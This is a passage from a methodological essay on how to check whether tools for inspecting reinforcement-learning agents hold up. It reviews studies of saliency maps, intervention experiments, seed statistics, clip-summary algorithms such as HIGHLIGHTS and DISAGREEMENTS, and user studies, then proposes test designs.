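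*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) identified 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used these heat maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three had further experimental support. Some claims were too vague for any experiment to refute, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

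Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, using versions of the Atari games Breakout and Amidar in which they could move the objects. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and according to a well-known story, trained agents deliberately dig a tunnel through the wall. The heat map for their agent was bright around a tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when they shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when they moved the bricks to the left and strengthened when they moved them to the right. Mirroring the scene didn't mirror the map either.

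In Amidar, where the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies, the score display was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by fixing it or replacing it with random numbers, and ran 50 samples of each for 1,000 steps. The agent earned less reward under all four changes, by amounts that depended on the change, but the score's brightness on the map stayed close to its original pattern. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 and was not statistically significant in all but one case. The displayed score therefore affected the agent's play, as the map suggested, but the map did not show how.

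The third claim was that enemies became brighter as they came closer. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, brightness had a statistically significant correlation with distance for two of the five enemies, but in opposite directions. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, none of the five correlations was significant. A researcher who had watched only the fourth enemy, with a correlation of −0.275, would have had a convincing but false explanation.

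Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but not for explaining it. That is fair, although their experiments cover only two games and one training algorithm. The Breakout test measured the heat map but not where the agent sent the ball, so it shows that the map was poor evidence for tunnel-digging but leaves open whether the agent aimed at tunnels. Counting how often the ball went through the relocated gap would have settled that question.

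A map can also highlight the wrong pixels. One test is to replace the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, and redraw the map. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the new maps should differ significantly from the original. A map that hardly changes can't be showing what the network learned.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran this test on five methods with 1,000 states from each of four games. Most of the maps changed as they should, except those from Noise Sensitivity, a method designed for Atari agents. Its maps changed very little when the last layer was randomized, even though that layer most directly affects the choice of action. The method adds up the changes in the scores of all the actions. When Huber and colleagues modified it to use only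 the score of the action the agent chose, the problem mostly went away.

Passing this test only shows that a map depends on the network in some way. Huber and colleagues therefore used a second test. They hid the whole image and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels the map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the agent's original output should return quickly.

The results depended heavily on the colours used to hide the pixels. One method makes its map by covering patches of the image in black. In the game Frostbite, it scored 5.65 for the agent's estimate of its situation when the test also hid pixels in black, while a random map scored 0.51. When the test used random colours, the method scored 0.56 and the random map 0.88. The high first score came from a test that closely resembled the way the map was made. With random colours and a score based on the agent's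 choice of action, random maps had the highest average in two of the four games, although the differences were far smaller than the variation between states.

No method did well on every version of the test, partly because these agents' outputs combine how good the situation is with how good each action is. Most methods often marked the game score as important, though the score indicates how well things are going but seldom what to do next. One method, SARFA, is designed to isolate the choice of action, and none of its maps that Huber and colleagues looked at marked the score. A tool that displays a heat map should therefore state which output the map explains. Otherwise a user can mistake a map of what affects the critic's output for a map of what affects the policy's, just as a user could misread the CoinRun agent's high value for the end wall.

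Newer work adds safeguards. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the heat on each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and follow the totals through training on a fixed set of images. Because the images don't change, a change in the totals must come from the network and not from an object's size or colour. They also compare agents trained under different conditions, repeat the main results with other heat-map methods, and test behaviour, for example by changing the colours of the bricks and score display in Breakout to see how well the agents coped. They report that the patterns in the maps corresponded to measurable differences in behaviour across three sets of tasks.

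This is much better than interpreting a few striking frames, but the totals cover only the objects that the researcher listed in advance. If the list for a coin-collecting agent contains the coin and the monsters but not the end wall, the profile can't show that the agent is heading for the wall. Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because similar methods can share an error. Beylier and colleagues accept that the profiles alone can't establish whether the policy uses a feature.

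Heat maps are hard to check, mainly because nobody has the right answer to compare them with. Maier and colleagues are trying to supply one by rebuilding the Atari console so that heat-map methods can be applied to it. Their two versions match a reference emulator exactly in memory and picture on all 64 games they support. Because every step of the machine is known, a researcher can check whether a map marks the parts that produced a pixel.

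The demonstration so far covers only the path from the joystick to the screen and doesn't include a ranking of methods. The console also differs from a trained network because engineers designed it, and its smooth gradients are substitutes for steps that are all-or-nothing. A method might fail on the console only because of these differences, and one that succeeds would still have to be shown to work on a learned system.

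### Testing by intervention

The stronger check is to use what a tool shows to predict how the agent will behave after a change, then make the change and see whether the prediction holds. If the coin were moved, the coin-seeker would pass this test and the right-goer would fail, whatever their heat maps looked like.

The change has to be fair. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds. The first, blurring or covering pixels, creates images that the game could never produce, and a network's response to such an image may reveal little about how it plays. It is better to change the game while preserving what matters, for example by reflecting a symmetrical scene. The third kind changes more than the researcher intended, as when moving a character also changes its distance from every enemy.

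Even moving the coin can have side effects, because a coin on a ledge changes how the ledge looks, and an agent might react to that. A sensible control is to compare how often the agent climbs up when the ledge holds the coin and when it holds a harmless object of the same size, in otherwise identical levels. If the agent has memory, an earlier change can still affect it. Restarting the episode before each change avoids this.

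Researchers can also intervene inside the network to test claims about how the agent works, as well as what it responds to. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). Their interface for a CoinRun agent combined heat maps with a method for grouping the network's internal signals, so users could see which signals responded to coins, enemies or obstacles. If the signals were labelled correctly, removing the influence of one should stop the agent from detecting one hazard without affecting its other skills.

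"Understanding RL Vision" edited an agent's weights by hand and counted which hazards the altered agents failed on. An agent edited to ignore buzzsaws mostly failed on buzzsaws, and the other edits had similarly specific effects. This is good evidence for the interface, because a wrong label would have led to the wrong failures. But the labels were incomplete. The agent edited to ignore buzzsaws still did better than the original agent did when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the network must have had another way of detecting them.

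*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied the approach to planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent with no built-in planning procedure that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's internal signals which squares the agent would later step on and which way it would push the boxes. The classifiers worked, but that alone doesn't show planning, since a network can contain information it never uses. So the researchers altered the signals to represent a different route, and the agent tended to follow the new one.

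Interventions can also mislead researchers, as lesioning (disabling a part and seeing what stops working) did with the microprocessor. If disabling part of an agent makes it lose the game, that part was necessary for something, but it may not have dealt specifically with coins or enemies. The buzzsaw experiment is more convincing because its prediction specified what would fail and what would not. Comparing the edit with a random one of the same size shows how much damage any edit would do. The researcher should also write the prediction down before running the agent, because almost any failure can be explained afterwards.

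## Checking whether a tool helps compare agents and training runs

A researcher can have complete, accurate records and still choose the worse of two training methods. Each run's score depends partly on its random seed, so the researcher has to judge whether a gap between two sets of runs would appear again with new seeds. To choose between two trained agents that earn the same return, the researcher needs to find a situation in which they act differently, and more runs don't help with that.

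### Comparing training methods

Most papers on deep reinforcement learning report only a few runs, usually 3 to 10 per task, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). The main reason is the computing time required. Five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" tested how much it matters that most comparisons use only a few training runs. It trained five published methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from each 100, treating each set as a separate experiment. The usual summary, the median score across the games, varied so much between sets that some published medians were far too high or too low. For example, the published figures put a method called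 OTR ahead of one called DER, but DER may be better.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared two sets of runs of the same method. The medians could differ by 20% even with 100 runs in each set. When they raised the scores in one set by 25%, they needed 25 runs to detect the improvement reliably from the median, and a 10% improvement required 100 runs. A tool that ranks methods by their median score over three or five runs will therefore often rank one above another by chance.

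A confidence interval shows how uncertain such a summary is. Bootstrapping is one way to calculate it. A program draws a new set of runs from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the summary. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the score that unlimited runs would give. In the Atari study, which covered 26 games, the intervals came close to this with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three.

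Agarwal and colleagues also recommend replacing the mean and the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. A single huge score can dominate the mean but not the interquartile mean, which also varies less between draws than the median does. Scores from several games first have to be put on the same scale. For Atari, a common scale sets random play at 0 and an average human at 1.

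### An example with eight seeds

Suppose a researcher trains methods A and B with eight seeds each and gets these invented scores:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 80, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 440 | 114, 116, 118, 120, 120, 122, 124, 126 |
| Mean | 140 | 120 |
| Interquartile mean | 100 | 120 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the mean | about 92 to 228 | about 117 to 123 |
| Share of A–B pairings won | 12.5% | 87.5% |

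A has the higher mean, but B has the higher interquartile mean. The rankings differ because of a single run, the one that scored 440. Dropping the two lowest and two highest scores from each leaves A with 95, 100, 100 and 105, which average 100, and B with 118, 120, 120 and 122, which average 120.

The last row comes from pairing every run of A with every run of B. A wins only 8 of the 64 pairings, all involving its best run. Agarwal and colleagues average this win rate over several tasks and call the result the probability of improvement. They calculated it for published claims about Procgen, a set of 16 games, and found that UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, the method it was supposed to improve on.

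The interval for A's mean is wide because the mean of each bootstrap draw depends heavily on how many copies of the 440 run it contains. About a third of the draws contain none and have a mean near 97, while a draw with three copies has a mean of about 226. B's whole interval lies inside A's, so a user who sees both intervals can tell that the means don't settle whether A or B is better.

The interquartile mean doesn't fully solve the problem either. About 7% of the draws contain three or more copies of the 440 run, so at least one copy remains after trimming, and the interval for A's interquartile mean reaches about 190. Agarwal and colleagues warn that bootstrapping is less useful for a few runs on a single task, such as the eight here.

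The right choice also depends on what the researcher plans to do. Someone who will train one agent should probably use B, because seven of A's eight runs did worse than B's worst. Someone who can train eight agents and keep the best might prefer A, provided the agent that scored 440 did so by doing the task. The score could instead be a logging error, or the agent could be collecting reward without doing the task. The researcher can't tell which from any summary of the scores, and has to load the checkpoint and watch some rollouts.

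To let a user notice all this, a tool has to show every run as its own point or curve, show the number of runs, and link each run to its rollouts. A dashboard that groups runs under an average curve must let the user ungroup them. Showing the mean next to the interquartile mean is also useful, since a large gap between them is a reason to look at the individual runs.

### Bands, failed runs and scoring rules

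Many tools draw a shaded band around the average curve. If the band is a confidence interval, it measures uncertainty about the average, not the range of the runs, although users often read it that way. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) explain in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the interval narrows as researchers add runs, even if the runs differ as much as before.

A band of one standard deviation around the mean measures spread but can miss failures. Tanaka and Mahmood trained two common algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, around 30% of the PPO runs failed, with scores near zero, and the band didn't reach them. For example, if 70% of runs score 800 and the rest score 0, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation is about 367, so the band runs from 193 to 927. The average curve in such a case also doesn't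 match any individual run.

Tanaka and Mahmood suggest drawing every run faintly and highlighting the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of performance. With eight runs, these are roughly the worst, middle and best, so a tool might as well show all eight clearly. Estimating the percentiles accurately requires many more runs, so they consider their method less applicable when each run takes a lot of compute. They argue that even with only five runs, it is better than a standard-deviation band.

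The interquartile mean can hide failures too. If B's two lowest scores were 0 instead of 114 and 116, its interquartile mean would still be 120. A researcher choosing a method for a physical robot would want to know about those two runs.

A method that always fails has almost no spread in its scores across runs, so a small spread doesn't by itself show that a method is good. When Tanaka and Mahmood compared the spread of four algorithms on 48 tasks, they left out 27 tasks on which at least one algorithm scored below 200 out of 1,000 even in its 95th-percentile run. On the remaining tasks, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles averaged about 29% of the possible range for PPO and 12% for TD-MPC, the steadiest algorithm.

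The tool also has to score every run by the same rule. Some papers report the average return at the end of training, while others report the highest return at any point, which rewards lucky measurements. A method called CURL appeared to beat another method, DER, when CURL was scored by a highest-return rule. When Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's rule to DER, DER scored far above CURL's reported results. Users can't detect this kind of error, however many runs there are, unless they can see which rule produced each number.

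### Choosing clips of one agent

The user has to watch the agents, preferably on levels where the coin has moved, to tell the one that seeks the coin from the one that goes right, because better statistics won't separate them. Nobody can watch thousands of episodes, so some tools, such as VISITOR, help users explore recorded sequences of states themselves, while others choose a few clips automatically.

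Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced an algorithm that chooses clips of moments when the agent's choice of action matters most. It uses the agent's action values. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and worst actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

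HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent and keeps a fixed number of clips. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one in the collection, HIGHLIGHTS replaces that clip with one showing the new state and the steps just before and after it. This can produce several clips of nearly the same event. To avoid this, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the collection and keeps the more important of the two. In Amir and Amir's study, people judged agents' capabilities better with HIGHLIGHTS than with baseline summaries, and better still with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Researchers still use HIGHLIGHTS for comparison, as in the user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

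The formula works well for dangers. If the coin-seeker stands at the edge of a pit, where jumping leads to an expected return of 9 and walking on ends the episode with nothing, the importance is 9. The formula works less well for showing which goal an agent pursues. Suppose the coin-seeker is six steps from the coin. Heading straight for it is worth $10 \times 0.99^5$, or 9.51. A step in the wrong direction adds two steps, because the action value assumes that the agent returns to its normal policy right afterwards, so that step is worth $10 \times 0.99^7$, or 9.32. The importance is only 0.19, so HIGHLIGHTS would fill its summary with pits, which both agents jump over, and leave out the turn towards the coin.

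It also needs an agent with action values. A standard PPO agent has a critic that estimates the values of states but not actions, so a tool would have to estimate action values first.

Which clips a viewer needs depends on how they predict what the agent will do. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) considered two ways of predicting an agent from examples. A viewer can expect it to repeat what it did in a similar state, or can work out its goal and predict from that. They found that people reason differently in different contexts, and that choosing clips to match a viewer's reasoning can improve their predictions. Someone who expects repetition needs clips from many parts of the level, while someone looking for a goal may need only the two or three clips in which the coin and the right-hand wall are in different directions.

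### Choosing clips of disagreement

Amitai and Amir (2021) argue in *I Don't Think So* that summarizing each agent separately is a poor way to compare agents. Two good agents may treat the same states as important and act identically in them, so their summaries look alike even if the agents differ elsewhere. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer can't tell what each agent would have done in the situations shown for the other.

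The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm puts both agents in the same situations. One agent, the leader, plays normally, and at each step the program checks which action the other agent would take. If the actions differ, the program lets the other agent continue for a few steps, records where it ends up, then returns it to the point where they disagreed. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which parts of the environment they visit.

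This can produce far more disagreements than anyone could watch, and many don't matter. Two cars may pass a lorry on different sides and end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore rank each disagreement by its outcome. They rescale each agent's action values to between 0 and 1 and rate a state by adding the two agents' highest values for it. The importance of a disagreement is the difference between the ratings of the two final states:

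$$\left| V(s_{\text{leader}}) - V(s_{\text{other}}) \right|, \quad \text{where } V(s) = V_{\text{leader}}(s) + V_{\text{other}}(s)$$

The importance is large when both agents agree that one of them has reached a better state. This helps identify the more skilful agent, but it can fail when the agents have different goals. Suppose the coin-seeker climbs to the coin and the right-goer runs past it. The coin-seeker rates its own final state 0.9 and the right-goer's 0.5, while the right-goer rates its own 0.9 and the coin-seeker's 0.5. Each state's ratings total 1.4, so the importance is zero and the most informative clip would rank last. Adding the sizes of the two agents' preferences, 0.4 each, would give 0.8 and move the clip to the top.

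Even with a better ranking, the method would find little on the training levels, because the two agents take the same route there. The tool has to run the method on altered levels, and the environment must let the program save a state and return to it.

### What the user studies found

Amitai and Amir tested the method on 74 people recruited online. The participants watched clips of agents playing Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river, and picked the better player in each of three pairs. Some participants saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries, and others saw separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries of the two agents. The better player was the one with the higher average score over ten games. The averages were 110,000 for an expert, 55,000 for an agent that saw oncoming cars less well, and 50,000 for one with half the training.

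People who saw the disagreements chose correctly more often for all three pairs, and each difference was statistically significant. Many of those who saw HIGHLIGHTS thought the expert was indecisive, apparently because one of its clips showed the frog hopping back and forth between logs.

This is good evidence that DISAGREEMENTS beats separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries at this task, but not that people need it, because a table of average scores would have identified the expert immediately. The other two agents were only 5,000 points apart after ten games each, so the right answer for that pair is less certain. Unlike the separate summaries, DISAGREEMENTS also shows both agents on one screen. Part of the benefit may come from seeing them side by side in the same situation, and a comparison with randomly chosen situations in that format would show how much.

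A second study, with 45 people, is closer to the coin problem. Its agents drove on a motorway with different priorities, such as speed or distance from other cars. Each participant used both methods to judge which agent showed a trait more strongly. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one pair of agents, but largely because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one driver happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For the other pair, DISAGREEMENTS did worse on one question, though not significantly. Confidence and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the methods in either study.

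A single unlucky set of clips can therefore affect a whole experiment. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) guarded against this by making ten sets of random clips for a motorway simulation and five for Ms. Pac-Man. Their participants (127 and 159 after screening) looked at one agent at a time rather than choosing between agents. They said which of two things the agent prioritised, such as speed or keeping to the right-hand lane, or whether it was indifferent. Someone who can do this for each agent should also be able to tell two agents apart.

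Septon and colleagues compared HIGHLIGHTS with the random clips, testing each with and without reward decomposition. An agent with reward decomposition learns a separate action value for each source of reward, such as speed and lane changes, and chooses actions based on their total. The participants saw these values as bars next to a still image.

The bars improved people's answers in both environments. Without the bars, HIGHLIGHTS clips beat random clips only in Ms. Pac-Man, and adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference overall. It may have helped when the rewards being compared were close in size. For a driver trained with 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, 55% of answers were right with both aids, 44% with the bars and random states, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS clips and 18% with random clips. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%, so people who saw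 only clips did no better than chance on this question. As in the studies by Amitai and Amir, better answers didn't come with clearly higher confidence or satisfaction.

Reward decomposition wouldn't expose the right-goer, though. The agent's only reward in training was the coin, so the decomposition would show a single bar labelled "coin", which could be high even as the agent ran towards the wall. The labels come from the training reward, so they can't reveal that the agent has learned to pursue something else. Reward decomposition also has to be built into the agent from the start of training, so a tool can't add it to an ordinary checkpoint.

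### Comparing groups of clips

People also compare clips to train agents. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they say which of two clips they prefer, and a network called a reward model learns from their answers to score the agent's behaviour. Usually, the system chooses the pairs and shows them one at a time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for comparing whole groups of clips.

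One half of the screen shows a circular chart of all the clips, in which similar behaviours form groups and small groups combine into larger ones. Users can click on a group or a single clip. Coloured lines connect clips they have already compared, and grey lines mark suggested comparisons, on which three copies of the reward model disagree. The other half plays the two selected groups, and users remove any clips that don't belong before choosing the better group.

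A choice between a group of five clips and a group of three produces five preferences, enough to include every clip at least once. Kompatscher and colleagues also tried using all 15 possible pairs, but the resulting agents often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

They first tested the method with simulated users in six environments, with five runs of each method. Agents trained by simulated users who explored the clips and compared groups of them did significantly better than agents trained by comparing one pair at a time. The reported improvement of 69.34% is probably a difference of about 0.69 on a rescaled score, where the middle half of the results spans one unit, rather than a ratio of returns. The improvements reported for the two steps from the baseline to the full method, 41.3% and 28.04%, add up to exactly 69.34%, whereas percentage increases in returns would compound.

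Much of the full method's advantage came from having more preferences, an average of 690 compared with 400 for the baseline. With equal numbers of preferences, the average rescaled scores were 0.920 for the full method and 0.582 for the baseline, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. A version that compared groups without exploration scored −0.003, significantly worse than the baseline. The simulated explorer also had an advantage over real users because it chose its groups by their true returns, which real users have to judge from the clips.

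Kompatscher and colleagues then asked ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning to train a one-legged hopping robot, giving feedback for 21 minutes in each interface. The group interface yielded 86.7% more preferences on average, but one choice between groups counts as several preferences, so people didn't necessarily make that many more judgements. Measured against the environment's true reward, 10.8% of preferences from the group interface were wrong, compared with 12.8% from the pairwise interface.

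The agents trained with groups earned 1,043 on average, against 648 for pairs, and did better in seven of the ten sessions. Kompatscher and colleagues rightly don't claim statistical significance, since ten coin tosses produce at least seven heads about 17% of the time. Participants liked the overview and the control, but found the interface harder to use. The main gain was in speed. The error rates, which are the most relevant result for judging evaluative power, show at most a small improvement in people's ability to recognise better behaviour.

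### A test with known answers

To test whether a tool helps people compare agents or training runs, an evaluator needs pairs where the better one or the difference between them is already known. The evaluator also needs a simple alternative to compare the tool against.

1. **Prepare the pairs.** For agents, train them on different rewards or levels and confirm the difference by measuring behaviour, such as how often each one collects a moved coin. For training methods, take a large set of runs as the answer and show users a small sample. Agarwal and colleagues published the individual runs from their experiments, which would serve for this. Add some pairs with no difference, made from two copies of one agent or two samples of runs from one method.
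2. **Ask a precise question.** "Which agent will collect more coins if we move them?" has a right answer, whereas "Which agent is better?" may not. Include "no difference" as an option.
3. **Divide the users at random.** Give one group the tool and the other return curves with randomly chosen clips. Both groups should have the same number of clips, of the same length and from the same levels, and the evaluator should prepare several random sets. If the tool's main contribution is to create altered levels, a third group with clips from the original levels will show how much that contributes.
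4. **Score the choices.** Count correct answers separately for the pairs that differ and the pairs that don't. A user who sees a difference everywhere will otherwise look perceptive. Record the time taken as well.

The evaluator can ask people how confident they feel but shouldn't count their confidence towards the score. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that people were often overconfident when identifying an agent's goal.

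If each person judges one pair, each group needs about 80 people for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% correct. Asking each person about several pairs reduces the number of people needed, but the analysis then has to treat each person, rather than each answer, as one data point, because one person's answers tend to be similar. If 80% of the tool's users and 78% of the others choose correctly, the tool has added little, even if both groups do much better than chance.

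## Checking whether researchers can build new views and experiments with a tool

A researcher who has watched an agent that learned to go right run past a moved coin will probably want something the tool doesn't offer, such as a chart of the agent's distance from the coin at every step. Eventually they will also have to change the training and check whether the next agent is better. Generative power covers both building new views and running new experiments, but each needs its own test.

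### Three principles for building views

In *Reification, Polymorphism and Reuse* (2000), Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay proposed three principles for making software more powerful without making it harder to use. Beaudouin-Lafon later presented them as a way to increase a model's generative power.

Reification means turning a concept into an object that the user can handle. In a word processor, for example, a style turns a set of fonts and margins into one named object that the user can edit and apply. Suppose someone using a reinforcement-learning tool circles 200 states in which the coin lies on a ledge. A simple highlight would vanish at the next click, but if the tool turns the selection into an object called "ledge states", the user can drop it into any view to see the agent's actions or the critic's estimates in those states.

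Polymorphism means that one command works on several types of object, as "copy" works on text, pictures and spreadsheet cells. It keeps the number of commands small even as reification adds new types of object. A reinforcement-learning tool could have a single "compare" command that accepts two checkpoints, two seeds or two saved sets of states. This also saves programming. With five types of data and six views, programmers have to write 30 connections if every view handles every type in its own way, but only 11 if all the types and views use a common format. The command still has to make sense for the object. If a user asks for the TD errors of an agent that has no critic, the tool should reject the request rather than draw a flat line at zero.

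Reuse makes earlier input available again, as "redo" does, or earlier output, as copy-and-paste does. A spreadsheet macro combines all three principles, since it turns commands into an object that the user can apply to new cells. The equivalent for agents is a recorded experiment in which the user loads a checkpoint, moves the coin, runs 50 rollouts, and separates the ones in which the agent collected the coin. The user can repeat this on a later checkpoint with one click. If each step stays editable, they can also replace "move the coin" with "remove the monsters".

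*Interaction Substrates* (Mackay and Beaudouin-Lafon, 2025) extended the principles from commands to their effects. A "sum" command has to be repeated whenever a number changes, whereas a spreadsheet formula updates the total automatically. The saved selection can work either way. "Ledge states" could be a fixed list of 200 states, or a rule that picks out every state with the coin on a ledge, including states from future runs. The fixed list is better for comparing checkpoints, because any change in the plot must then come from the agent. The rule is better for following training as it happens, but an apparent improvement may only mean that the newer runs contain easier ledges. The tool has to show the user which kind of selection a plot uses.

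They also added two principles, specialization and adjustment. Specialization includes turning an existing arrangement into a template by replacing some of its objects with placeholders. For example, a template could be a page of four linked views with a blank for the agent. Adjustment lets the user override one value without losing the rest of the arrangement. A team could, for instance, change the definition of success for one game and keep the shared definition for the others.

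The evidence for the principles is mostly that people have designed things with them. Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay applied them to cpn2000, an editor for Petri nets, and users in preliminary tests found it easier and more efficient than its predecessor. But the new editor also introduced two-handed input, see-through tool palettes and circular menus, and its users had helped to design it, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the principles. Mackay and Beaudouin-Lafon consider a controlled study of such design concepts impractical, because design is too complex to trace the difference between two designs to a single idea. The principles are therefore useful for raising questions about a tool, but a tool shouldn't pass just because it follows them.

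### Four building tasks

The scorer can turn the principles into four tasks and watch someone attempt them. That person should not have helped make the tool and should work only from its public documentation.

| Task | Example | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Add a data stream | Record the distance between the character and the coin at every step | The new stream appears beside the built-in ones and matches values worked out by hand |
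| Combine views | Select the steps at which the distance grows, and show the critic's estimates and the video for those steps | A selection made in one view carries over to the others |
| Share the result | Send the page to a colleague | The colleague opens it on another machine and gets the same numbers without help |
| Change the environment | Use the page for Sokoban, with the distance from a box to its target | The user describes the new environment and leaves the views alone |

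The user has to complete all four tasks without changing the tool's core code. Someone who edits the core has to redo the work whenever a new version comes out, and colleagues with the standard version can't open the result. The scorer can compare the core code before and after the tasks to check that it hasn't changed. Vizarel's plug-ins, UNIPO's extensibility and the custom panels of general dashboards all help with some of these tasks.

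A new data stream can appear on the screen and still contain wrong values. Many training programs restart the environment as soon as an episode ends, so the distance to the coin recorded at the last step may come from the start of the next level. The chart then shows the distance increasing suddenly just as the agent reaches the coin. The user should therefore work out a few values by hand, including one from the end of an episode.

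To reproduce a shared chart, a colleague also needs the saved selection, the checkpoint, the seed and the filter settings. Without them, someone who gets a different chart can't tell whether the agent has changed or only the settings.

### How researchers test toolkits

Researchers in human-computer interaction have a similar problem evaluating toolkits, which are software for building other software. People can make so many different things with a toolkit that no test covers more than a few. In 2018, Ledo, Houben and colleagues reviewed 68 toolkit papers in *Evaluation Strategies for HCI Toolkit Research* and found four ways of evaluating toolkits: demonstrations, studies of use, measurements of technical performance, and checklists.

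Demonstrations were by far the most common kind of evidence. Of the 68 papers, 66 showed examples built with the toolkit, and 19 offered no other evidence. A demonstration proves that someone can build the example, but that person is often the toolkit's author. Ledo and colleagues point out that a demonstration may therefore not show that anyone else can use the toolkit, and that it is sometimes unclear who would want the example. Authors can also choose examples that suit their toolkit's design.

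Rebuilding other people's work demonstrates a tool's generality better than making new charts, because the tool's maker can't invent an example that happens to be easy. For instance, the maker of a reinforcement-learning tool could rebuild Tanaka and Mahmood's plot of individual runs and the paired clips from DISAGREEMENTS. If the tool can produce both without changes to its core code, the claim that it is general is much more credible than if the maker had only designed two new charts.

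Just over half of the papers (35) included outside users. For judging generative power, the most informative of these studies compare a toolkit with another one or with no toolkit. One study measured lines of code and development time with a new toolkit, an older one, and plain Java. Another compared a full prototyping tool with a version that lacked its main features, which helps show what those features contribute. Some researchers also let students take a toolkit away and build whatever they like, often for about a week. This is more realistic than an hour in a laboratory, although the students usually get instructions and direct access to the toolkit's makers.

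Tests with users can mislead as well. The chosen tasks may favour the toolkit, and a toolkit can be easy to use without being useful. Ledo and colleagues also cite the "usability trap" from Dan Olsen's *Evaluating User Interface Systems Research* (2007). Usability tests assume that people can use a system right away, that everyone can do the same standard task, and that the problem is small enough for a test session. New toolkits rarely fit these assumptions. A tool that takes a week to learn and then saves an hour a day would do badly in a one-hour test, so the scorer should time the user's fifth new view as well as the first.

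Eighteen papers measured technical performance. Such measurements can show, for example, how many states a tool can hold before selecting them becomes slow, but not how hard the tool is to use. A view that takes only ten lines of code may still be difficult to build if those lines are obscure. Ledo and colleagues suggest that authors look for cases where their own technical claims fail. Checklists, including one by Olsen, need no participants, but no paper in the sample relied on a checklist alone.

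Ledo and colleagues warn that these counts don't show which method is best, and argue that the claim being made should determine how a tool is evaluated. If a tool's makers claim that researchers can build new views with it, the evidence has to come from researchers other than the makers.

### The retraining test

Testing whether a tool leads to better training takes longer, because the outcome is a new agent. The test can follow the same pattern as the toolkit comparisons:

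1. Choose a fault that the participants won't recognise from the literature. Anyone who has read about CoinRun will suggest moving the coin without opening the tool. A planted fault in an unfamiliar game avoids this. Reserve some altered levels for the final score.
2. Divide the researchers at random. Give one group the tool, and give the other the same data in plain files with an ordinary plotting library. Any difference then comes from the tool rather than from having more data.
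3. Ask each person to write down one change to the training, the reason for it, and what they expect to happen.
4. Retrain the agent with each change, using several seeds and the same number of steps. Also retrain it several times with no change.
5. Measure how the new agents behave on the reserved levels, and count the people in each group whose change worked.

The experimenter needs the unchanged runs because a new seed sometimes fixes a fault by luck. Suppose 20% of unchanged runs produce an agent that passes. A change that has no effect then has a 20% chance of passing if the experimenter trains only one agent. If the change has to pass with at least four of five seeds, that chance falls to 0.7%.

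Each person should also be limited to one change, because someone with five attempts is more likely to find a repair even by guessing. If the experimenter allows several, they should retrain the agent with the best change using new seeds, because the best of five noisy results usually overstates how well the change works.

The written reason helps because a change can work by accident. Suppose a participant thinks the agent saw too few levels and proposes generating more. If the generator also moves the coin, the new agent will probably improve even though the diagnosis was wrong. Retraining on more levels with the coin still at the right end would expose the mistake.

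With 40 participants and five seeds, the test needs 200 training runs, or fewer if several people propose the same change. At three hours each, that is 600 hours of computing, which is manageable for a simple game but not for a large language model. Even 40 people may be too few. If 12 of 20 people with the tool found a working repair and only 5 of 20 without it did, a gap at least that large would occur about 5% of the time even if the tool made no difference.

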